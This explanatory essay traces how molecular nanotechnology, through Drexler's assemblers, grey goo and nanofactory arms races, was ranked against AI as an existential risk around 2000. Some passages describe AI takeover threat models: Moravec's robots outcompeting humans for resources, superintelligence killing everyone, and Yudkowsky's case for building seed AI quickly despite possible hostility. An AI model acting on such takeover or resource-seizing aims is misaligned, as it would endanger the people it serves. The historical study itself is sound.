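# Nanotechnology and AI as early existential-risk priorities: why one concern faded and the other grew

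## What was molecular nanotechnology, and who worried about it?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which molecular machines would build products, and copies of themselves, by placing molecules in exact positions. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in the 1980s, and nobody has yet built such a machine. Its supporters expected it to bring cheap goods, tiny computers and medical devices that could repair living cells, but many of them also thought it might kill everyone.

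That fear made molecular nanotechnology one of the first topics in the study of existential risk. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if civilisation later recovered. Around 2000 the small groups that discussed such risks feared molecular nanotechnology at least as much as artificial intelligence. About fifteen years later they rarely discussed it and focused mostly on AI. Without knowing what Drexler proposed and who took him seriously, it is hard to tell whether that change reflects good judgment or luck.

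### The assembler

Drexler first proposed molecular nanotechnology in a scientific journal paper, *Molecular engineering* (1981), which argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. His book for the general public, *Engines of Creation* (1986), began by contrasting this technology with all manufacturing so far, which moves atoms in bulk, from chipping flint to etching silicon. Even the transistors of the mid-1980s held trillions of atoms each, whereas the new technology would control individual molecules.

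The machine for this job was the assembler, a hypothetical nanoscale device that guides chemical reactions to build structures, including more assemblers. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the scale of molecules.) *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of such designs by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), reproduces Drexler's original picture. It shows a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape and sends mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and building material. The arm presses a few atoms against a chosen spot on the unfinished product, a bond forms, and the arm moves on. Drexler expected about a million of these steps per second, since fast enzymes already process molecules at nearly that rate.

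This kind of chemistry, called mechanosynthesis, makes chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, as with the tip of a scanning-probe microscope, an instrument that can feel and push single atoms with a very sharp needle. Ordinary chemists mix molecules and let them collide at random, so they have little control over where a small molecule attaches to a large one. Drexler imagined a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and a chemist who wants to remove exactly one of them. Stirring will seldom do it, but a machine that holds the molecule still and brings a tool to the right place could. Freitas and Merkle point out that the machine could also push, supplying the energy for a reaction that would not otherwise happen.

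Drexler claimed that assemblers would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Readers often took the assembler for a machine that could make anything at all, which is somewhat broader than what he claimed. The phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and elsewhere in the book he wrote that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

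Assemblers would be able to build more assemblers. The plan depended on this because a single assembler would be far too slow to make anything of useful size. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one arm placing a million atoms per second would need about 1.6 trillion years to put them together. An engineer would need an astronomical number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have each one build others. This ability also led to the fear of grey goo, a scenario in which machines consume the biosphere to make copies of themselves.

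### Living cells as proof

Drexler had no assembler to show, so he argued from biology that one was feasible. Every living cell contains ribosomes, programmable molecular machines that follow instructions on a strand of RNA to join amino acids into a protein in the specified order. Some bacteria swim using a reversible rotary motor. Biologists had also separated the ribosome into more than fifty molecules and recombined them in a test tube into working ribosomes, which suggested that the machinery doesn't need anything unique to living things to work.

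Drexler argued that molecular machines already perform a range of basic functions, and that engineers can combine parts that perform those functions into more complex machines. He concluded that "assemblers definitely are feasible".

He also used the cell to answer objections. One was that heat makes molecules jitter too much for precise work. But the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations, because its enzymes proofread the copy. Another objection was that evolution has never produced an assembler in billions of years. Drexler replied that evolution moves in small steps and cannot shut down the system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes to install a different one, so the absence of natural assemblers is little evidence about whether engineers could make them.

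This evidence is strong for the first part of the proposal and much weaker for the last. Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular machines can exist, but they are soft, work in water, and make only proteins. The assembler was meant to be stiff and tough, to work in a vacuum in some designs, and to bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern. Drexler remarked that no cell makes diamond fibre. He proposed a series of stages in which biochemists would design new proteins, protein machines would build machines from tougher materials, and some of those machines would be assemblers. Whether these stages were achievable later became the main point of dispute between Drexler and his scientific critics.

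Even the first step was out of reach in 1986, because biochemists did not know how to design a protein chain that would fold into the right shape. Drexler acknowledged this but still expected these developments to sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036.

### The nanofactory

Drexler's technical treatment followed in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and his book *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanosystems* covers thermal vibration, placement errors, energy loss and mechanosynthesis, then gears, bearings, mechanical computers and complete manufacturing systems. By the end of the book, Drexler has replaced the free-standing assembler with something closer to an ordinary industrial plant.

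A nanofactory is a hypothetical desktop-sized factory in which fixed molecular machines make products, with no free-roaming replicators. In Drexler's version, as Freitas and Merkle explain it, the factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules, then sorts and orients them. Molecular mills, which work like machinery on a production line, make blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms join these into larger blocks, and larger arms join those. The system has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the last, and it delivers an object of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres in roughly an hour. Engineers in the field call this convergent assembly. Drexler illustrated it with a car. A robot builds the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, so that only ten levels separate the car from its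 molecules.

The nanofactory solves the speed problem with a great many specialised machines fixed in place. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix started from the same premise, that one nanoscale fabricator cannot build large products, and worked out how to combine many small ones in one programmable system.

The new design also changed the danger. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that manufacturing systems need no ability to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. According to the Foresight Institute's press release, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a machine removed from such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The factory as a whole, however, might still make another factory. By Freitas and Merkle's figures, a one-kilogram system could duplicate itself in about an hour if it could produce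 all of its own components. Drexler's redesign thus removed the artificial microbes but kept the explosive growth in output, which is why worries about weapons could outlast worries about grey goo.

### Two meanings of one word

In *Engines of Creation*, "nanotechnology" meant the control of individual atoms and molecules by molecular machines. The word is now mostly used in the sense given by the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, which defines it as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual and useful ways. That definition covers carbon nanotubes, microscopes that image single atoms, and DNA origami, which folds DNA into designed shapes. None of these lets anyone manufacture a large object from a data file with atomic precision.

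The distinction matters when judging the people who worried. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), found arguments that Drexler's kind of technology could cause a global catastrophe, but reported no known arguments that the other kinds could. Someone who says that nanotechnology arrived and the world survived it is therefore talking about a different technology, and decades of safe nanomaterials are almost no evidence about whether assemblers would be safe.

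Drexler later preferred a narrower name, atomically precise manufacturing (APM), for factory-like production of large objects with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy kept APM separate from "molecular nanotechnology", by which its staff meant the small mobile assemblers he had described in 1986. It reported that Drexler considered his analysis of those assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of APM. Usage varied, though, and the 2004 press release applies "molecular nanotechnology" to nanofactories as well.

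### The people and their institutions

Christine Peterson and Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out. According to its own *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, the institute aimed from the beginning both to promote the development of nanotechnology and to study the problems that could follow. The people who first raised the alarm were also the technology's keenest advocates. They had a motive to believe it was coming soon, so outsiders had less reason to take their forecasts at face value.

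Much of the conversation took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and attracted transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) names the philosopher Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg, the designer Natasha Vita-More and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's most active and influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

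In September 1998 the list debated the "singularity" of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress much harder to understand than those of the past. The economist Robin Hanson had asked for the discussion. In Finney, Hanson, Vinge and colleagues' *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), one member, John Clark, treats AI, nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers as alternative ways to reach the same upheaval. Bostrom's analysis combined nanotechnology with uploading, the copying of a human mind into software. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing. He added that Drexler had also privately voiced dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

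Three more organisations formed around these circles. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began in July 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Phoenix and Mike Treder set up the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the effects of molecular manufacturing on society and security. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it gave existential risk research a base at a major university until it closed in 2024.

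Many of the same people were involved in these organisations. Drexler co-founded Foresight, wrote the 2004 paper with the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. There he turned to AI risk and developed a view of advanced AI as a collection of services, which the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists as Comprehensive AI Services. Bostrom and Sandberg both went from the Extropians list to the Oxford institute, and Yudkowsky went from the list to the Singularity Institute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supervised Drexler's thesis and wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. Because the organisations had largely learned their worries from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

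### What these circles meant by AI

Around 2000, this group's central idea about AI was seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human and improves its own design until it surpasses humans. Nobody in the group had anything like today's language models in mind. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, wanted a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought building it would take a tremendous amount of original programming, and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in game-playing and circuit design.

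The expected end point was superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky at first called the desirable version Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI designed to be reliably benevolent. When he wrote the plan, he was campaigning to build superhuman AI quickly, largely as a defence against nanotechnology. He later came to almost the opposite view, that anyone who builds it will kill everybody.

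These writers also saw the two technologies as linked. In his foreword, Minsky looked ahead to intelligent machines that engineers would assemble from trillions of nanoscale processors. The Foresight Institute expected each technology to advance the other. It thought nanofactories would make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, and that AI systems running on those computers could design new nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human engineers. If so, whichever technology came first might soon lead to the other.

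## How could nanotechnology have caused a catastrophe?

Fears about molecular nanotechnology rested on how fast its machines could copy themselves. Drexler claimed in *Nanosystems* that production systems could double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), a figure Open Philanthropy repeated in its summary of the book. Growth that fast could have led to disaster if replicators escaped by accident, if someone released them on purpose, or if states armed with nanofactories went to war.

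### The arithmetic of doubling

A one-kilogram system that doubles in mass every 10,000 seconds would reach about a thousand tonnes after 20 doublings, or 2.3 days, and about 1.1 billion tonnes after 40 doublings, or 4.6 days. Nearly all of the growth comes at the end, so anyone who wants to stop it has to act while there is still little to see.

A factory that copied itself only once a day could still become a billion factories in a month. Chris Phoenix discussed this example in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), interview notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell compiled for Open Philanthropy's investigation.

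These figures hold only if nothing runs out. The machines need feedstock, so either someone supplies purified molecules by the billion tonnes or the machines gather and process their own raw material. They also need energy, and they have to get rid of the heat. Robert Freitas, using an estimate of Drexler's, assumed that a system not designed for efficiency would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram it builds. In the fortieth doubling the system adds about 550 million tonnes in 10,000 seconds, so its waste heat would be about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 3% of the sunlight that warms the Earth. Five doublings later the machines would give off as much heat as the sun supplies, so growth would have to slow well before they had consumed the biosphere.

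### Accidental grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described the worst case, in which tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start it. The physicist Freeman Dyson had already raised the worry in a 1972 lecture, and Freitas and Merkle name him as perhaps one of the first scientists to do so.

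For this to happen, someone would have to build a self-replicating machine that works outdoors without help. It would then have to escape, draw materials and energy from its surroundings, and multiply faster than anyone could destroy it. Living things would be its best source because they contain both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has far too little energy to run it.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made what he called a first effort to quantify the danger of "ecophagy", his word for machines eating the ecosystem. He estimated that the simplest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, whereas the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing impeded them, the descendants of a single replicator could convert all the carbon in living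 things in about 10,000 seconds.

Freitas then worked out what would slow the replicators down. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. The time needed to spread would therefore help against an accident, which presumably starts in one place, but hardly at all against a planned attack. Shortages of some chemical elements could also slow copying. The machine parts that Drexler and others had designed contain much more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas expected that designers could reduce the problem for other scarce elements by choosing different materials.

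Heat was the most important limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. Even if the planet reached the boiling point of water, their last doubling would take more than a day. If they kept the Earth's average temperature to about 27°C, heat would begin to slow them when they had converted only 0.001% of the biomass, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. Very slow replicators would instead be limited by plant regrowth. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to overcome it.

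These results depend heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and at that efficiency the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient. He also thought early nanomachines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has refined over billions of years. He estimated that photosynthesis uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes. The comparison with biology is a good reason to expect the first replicators to release a lot of heat, but it does not rule out more efficient ones later.

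Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would allow early detection, provided that somebody was watching and had defences ready. His numbers make an overnight end of the world look unlikely, but a warning of 20 months is of little use to people who cannot destroy the machines. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians list, Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often stayed with generalities, but added that he had a number of concerns.

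The most direct protection against accidents is to build replicators that cannot survive in the wild. Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to do this. In the "broadcast architecture", the machines carry no instructions and must receive them from outside. In the "vitamin architecture", they depend on parts or energy that only their operators supply. In one proposed system that uses both, tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number could double repeatedly inside a laboratory. Every arm needs ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, so the growth would stop if someone switched off the power.

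The Foresight Institute turned this idea into a rule for developers in its 2000 guidelines, which said that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines were voluntary, so they could help a careful laboratory avoid a mistake but could not restrain anyone who wanted a dangerous replicator. Freitas went further and called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-replicating machines that forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation.

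Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturing needs no free-roaming replicators. Drexler's main reason, given in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), was that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", although he still held that physical law permits it. He also regretted the name and said that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

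This argument works well against accidents. A desktop factory that runs on purified feedstock has none of the equipment needed to extract materials from a forest, and an engineer would be unlikely to add all of it by mistake. According to Phoenix, grey goo would need a miniature mobile factory, a mobile feedstock processor, a small efficient computer for each machine, a system for harvesting materials, and a size too small to clean up easily. The argument also predated 2004, so it was not a sudden retreat that year. Freitas had already written in 2000 that such machines were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, and Drexler said that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to drop small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier.

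The lack of a commercial incentive to make grey goo does less to rule out a deliberate attack, because it matters little to someone whose aim is destruction. Phoenix himself thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually.

### Deliberate release

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated deliberate misuse as a greater concern than an accident. In his scenario, an attacker releases self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, which eat the biosphere or destroy it by poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sun. He argued that a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed and the defence did not. It would also be hard to control who had the weapon, because nanotechnology would not need the rare isotopes or large industrial plants that governments can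 watch for to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

Drexler and his followers imagined defending against such an attack with an "active shield", a worldwide system of nanomachines that would work somewhat like an immune system. By Freitas's calculations, about 10²¹ robots could inspect every cell of every plant, animal and other complex organism about once a year, spending 100 seconds on each cell. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use some ten gigawatts of power, around 0.1% of what humans generated at the time. The shield would therefore need modest amounts of material and energy, but it would depend on a mature nanotechnology of its own and would have to be inside most living things before the attack began.

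Freitas was more hopeful about defence than Bostrom was. He expected a competent attacker's machines to spread and multiply as secretly as possible at first, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. During the first phase, the defenders have several advantages. They can prepare large numbers of machines in advance, their machines don't have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the advantage of advance preparation remains in full.

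He illustrated this with an attack on one human body. About 5 × 10¹² robots, each two thousandths of a millimetre across and weighing about 40 grams in total, could kill a person in one second. If the body's defences could detect a total of one milligram, the attacker could hide only about 100 million robots, which would need about 60 years to do the same damage. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the defenders find the machines during the first phase.

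Defenders might have very little time to stop "gray dust", airborne replicators that use sunlight and the carbon in the air to build a layer of dust that blots out the sun. In Freitas's example, they block 1% of the sky's light after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, so a defender who waited for a measurable dimming would have about three and a half hours. Freitas proposed an elaborate defence using a worldwide net of fine fibres. A million sites would each launch an 88-kilogram load of defensive robots, which would clear the atmosphere in about a day. He also noted that the dust could not keep growing exponentially once it had blocked the light, and that better dust monitors might reveal it much earlier. But someone would still have to manufacture the net and position it at a million sites beforehand.

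Others doubted that anyone would want such a weapon. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper in the Foresight Institute's online archive, Mark Gubrud (1997) discussed the "genocide germ" that kills people with certain DNA patterns. He accepted that it was possible, but thought it dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose war machine no longer depended on people. His objection is convincing for a state that wants to win a war, but much less so for a suicidal group, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

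The alternative to a shield was to stop the research. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity "relinquish" the most dangerous new technologies. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts that his essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were resolved. Freitas and Merkle answered that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. This is plausible if many countries are close to success, but the argument is much weaker if nobody is close, because a ban would then sacrifice little protection.

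### War between states with nanofactories

The third scenario requires only nanofactories that can make weapons and more nanofactories, not replicators in the wild. In the article that dismissed grey goo, Drexler wrote that the main danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies amid economic and strategic competition.

Gubrud set out the military argument in 1997. He expected no race while assemblers were still a distant prospect, but thought one would probably begin once it seemed that a five-year effort could produce them. He argued that a large lead would be very expensive to gain, and that countries unable to afford a crash programme might still be only a few years behind. He therefore expected several states to acquire molecular manufacturing at roughly the same time.

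Strategists call an arms race unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead. Gubrud argued that self-replicating production virtually guarantees this, because each generation of copying a state misses roughly halves its forces relative to its rival's. If copying takes 15 minutes, as he supposed, a state that starts an hour late is behind by 16 to 1. With the doubling time from *Nanosystems*, a state that starts a day late is behind by about 400 to 1. The gap lasts only until the leader starts running out of materials or energy, but the leader might already have attacked by then. Even a government that only suspected its rival of starting would have a strong reason to start too.

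The heat limit that slows grey goo would slow this arms race much less. Thirty doublings of a one-kilogram factory would produce about a million tonnes of hardware. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building it would take about 10¹⁷ joules, which a one-terawatt power supply could deliver in about 30 hours. One terawatt is roughly a tenth of the power humans generated when Freitas wrote. Few countries could supply that much at first, but a country could build up over weeks and still arm far faster than any country ever has.

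A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first gains a significant advantage. Gubrud thought this danger would be greatest at sea and in space, where the forces of both sides would mix. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to the nearest enemy and could strike it sooner. One side could send a coded order in advance and attack everywhere at the same instant. The other side's warning could travel no faster than light, and in practice somewhat slower, so many of its weapons would be destroyed before they could respond. Submarines had helped keep the Cold War stable because they were hard to find, but swarms of tiny sensors would make them easy to find.

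Gubrud also asked whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. A state with nanofactories might dig deep shelters for its whole population within days, build interceptors in almost any number, and send insect-sized saboteurs to disable enemy missiles. But its rival could use the same technology to build nuclear warheads by the million, and radiation might be especially harmful to nanomachines. Gubrud did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. He argued that rivals would fear a disarming attack, and that this fear would be enough to drive the arms race.

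Economic change could make matters worse. If countries could make almost everything from local materials, they would trade less and lose one of their main reasons to keep the peace. Workers would lose their wages, and the same machines would open up the oceans, Antarctica and space to rival claims. These are the weakest parts of Gubrud's paper, since they depend on forecasting world politics after a complete economic upheaval. He acknowledged that a golden age of plenty was also possible, though he doubted the transition would be smooth.

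Phoenix and Treder returned to the subject in 2008 in a chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Phoenix was still most concerned about weapons when he spoke to GiveWell in 2014. His examples included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance and objects that alter the local climate by concentrating sunlight. He thought it would be much easier to attack with nanofactories than to defend against them, given the scale, quantity and variety of the weapons they could make. A defender would have to prepare for all of these, and new designs would appear quickly because the factory could build and test a prototype on the spot. Unlike nuclear powers, neither side could confidently estimate the losses from a war. A country might attack its rival's technological base, or impose massive surveillance on it, to keep it from getting nanofactories.

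This view conflicts with Freitas's point that machines are easier to break than to build. The two can be partly reconciled, because Freitas was comparing a prepared defender with replicators that still had to multiply, while Phoenix was thinking of states that could attack each other's factories and cities. In such a war, the ease of breaking things also helps the attacker. Neither man could test his view, because nobody knew what the weapons would be.

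Cheap production would extend the danger beyond governments. Nanofactories would use common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and Open Philanthropy staff noted that a small group might mass-produce weapons cheaply. They guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler suggested that manufacturers could design nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This might stop an ordinary user, but a government that builds its own factories could omit the restriction.

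The proposed remedies for war were therefore political. Gubrud wanted states to let treaty partners monitor their territory, and to ban weapons in orbit before an arms race began there. He thought inspectors could verify that nobody was building a large stock of weapons, because a stockpile is easier to see than a laboratory. In the long run he saw no safe alternative to an integrated international security system. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, similarly urged the arms-control community to address the new technology, under the heading of an "inner space treaty". Phoenix came to prefer open development by hobbyists and academics over a secret government programme, after earlier holding the opposite view, because open development would be gradual and less likely to give one country a dangerous lead. He was also somewhat reassured that people had not pursued many of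 the dangerous uses of biotechnology.

### What had to be feasible

All the nanotechnology scenarios depend on molecular machines that can make more molecular machines, and scientists never settled whether anyone could build them. Grey goo, whether accidental or deliberate, would also require a tiny machine that can find food, digest many kinds of living matter and work in the open. A war would require only factories that sit indoors and use prepared chemicals. Someone who believed nanofactories were possible could therefore reject grey goo entirely and still have good reason to worry about war.

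Working nanofactories would let production keep doubling for as long as supplies lasted, which would give an advantage to whoever started early. War would also require governments to distrust one another, fail to agree on inspections and decide that striking first is better than waiting. Gubrud could cite the Cold War as evidence that states race even when they foresee the danger, but it ended without a nuclear exchange. Even a terrible war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote only that a war fought with nanotechnology could cause destruction on that scale.

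Gubrud also thought that most of his argument would still hold if assemblers proved unworkable. Advanced AI could run mines, factories and weapons without human workers, and a fully automated production system can in principle build more of itself, though much more slowly than a molecular one. States with such systems would face essentially the same pressure to start early and strike first.

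## How did the early documents rank nanotechnology against AI?

Most of the early writers who ranked the two technologies thought nanotechnology was more likely to kill everyone, though some put AI close behind. Some who ranked nanotechnology as the greater danger wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, because they hoped it would protect humanity from nanotechnology.

### Drexler and Joy

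Drexler ended his 1986 chapter on the dangers of assemblers by writing that nanotechnology and AI could bring "the ultimate tools of destruction", and that people could use both with care to build tools of peace. That sentence gives the two equal weight, but his proposed precautions give more weight to nanotechnology. He wanted several layers of protection for assemblers. Developers would work behind multiple walls or in space, and would limit how many times a replicator could copy itself. The public would get assemblers that make only approved products. Experimenters would use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair and a charge that burns the contents if someone breaks in. He also suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made. He expected these precautions only to buy time for building defences.

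He was calmer about AI. He thought engineers could make AI systems reliable by building them from many different parts that propose ideas, criticise them and reject some on ethical grounds, much as a scientific community catches its members' mistakes. He also thought machines that think a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts. He concluded that people could probably make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards", and could use some of them to check others. His argument relied largely on analogies with science and constitutional government, and it works only if the systems don't all share the same fault.

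Drexler's defence against replicators also depended on AI, so the hope that AI could protect people from nanotechnology already existed in 1986. If the group that led in assemblers had automated engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers, it could do a million years' worth of engineering in one year. Drexler thought that would be enough to design reliable active shields.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought these fears to readers of *Wired*. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics, by which he meant intelligent machines, because all three could produce things that copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone.

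Joy did not rank the three, but he did give dates for two of them. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030. Physicists had earlier convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Both dates depended on this news. Joy inferred from it that computers could keep improving for another 30 years, and that profits from the new circuits would draw money into every kind of nanotechnology. The news supported his forecast about computing power fairly directly, but it was much weaker evidence about assemblers, because a molecule that works as a switch can't put other molecules in place.

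His fear of AI also differed from the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom later made familiar, because it didn't depend on anyone programming a machine badly. He took it partly from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to compete with people for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to the way North American mammals wiped out most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents.

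Joy cited two estimates of the overall danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of getting through. Neither estimate separates the danger of nanotechnology from that of AI. *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a March 2000 post on the Extropians list, called Joy's article thoughtful and informed but "quite anti-extropian".

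### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky ranked nanotechnology against AI. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), a reply dated 25 March 1999, quotes his estimates from an Extropians post. Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, and probably less. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superhuman intelligence was 2020, although his own project, Elisson, might manage it by 2006 if everything went well.

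The 30% was his estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival. He did not divide the remaining 70% among nanotechnology, AI and other risks, so it is not his estimate of the chance that nanotechnology would cause extinction. The dates are a better guide to his priorities, because he expected the war several years before the AI.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He thought AI was the best candidate for creating a Singularity, by which he meant the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. He concluded that people had to build AI before anyone could fight a nanotechnological war.

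To see whether this was possible, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it using other experts' guesses and later developments. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

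The gaps between these dates mattered more to him than the dates themselves. He thought AI was relatively easy to speed up with money and programmers, so a determined effort could perhaps gain the ten or fifteen years it needed. Uploading would have to gain about thirty, which he considered basically impossible. He therefore thought AI was the only kind of superhuman mind that could arrive in time, and he set his target dates of 2005 to 2010 with the nanotechnology deadline in mind. He also warned supporters of uploading not to sabotage AI projects, since infighting would delay both and make nanowar more likely.

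He had little evidence for such a confident forecast. He cited Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and war as one of the arguments that had convinced him, but admitted that he found it difficult to picture the descent into chaos. He could not find an explanation of what stages nanotechnology would go through, what weapons each stage would allow or how long the software would take to write. He still projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, though he called the dates his best guesses.

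Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He thought a war was far more likely than grey goo, and far more deadly, so his first priority was to keep some people alive in space stations. But he thought the most effective single preparation was to design a seed AI in advance that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would provide. With that much computing power, a huge search might make up for a poor design. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second while Garry Kasparov examined two.

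He expected a war within a few years, and this urgency affected how he thought about AI's own risks. One of his nightmares was that nervous directors would interfere with a nearly finished seed AI, for instance by demanding rules like the ones Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought such rules were unworkable, and he considered leaving the design alone a risk people had to take.

### Den Otter's case for fearing AI more

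Den Otter, who was also on the list, disagreed with this order. In the March exchange, he argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating nanotechnology and underestimating "Powers", the list's word for superhuman minds. He described the difference as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He thought nanotechnology would be a fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and that some people could escape it by moving to Mars.

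Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He dismissed the Mars colony as impractical and said that, if he had to choose between "ravenous goo" and a Power, he would take his chances with the Power because it might be benevolent, whereas goo would never spare anyone. He concluded that people should build an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

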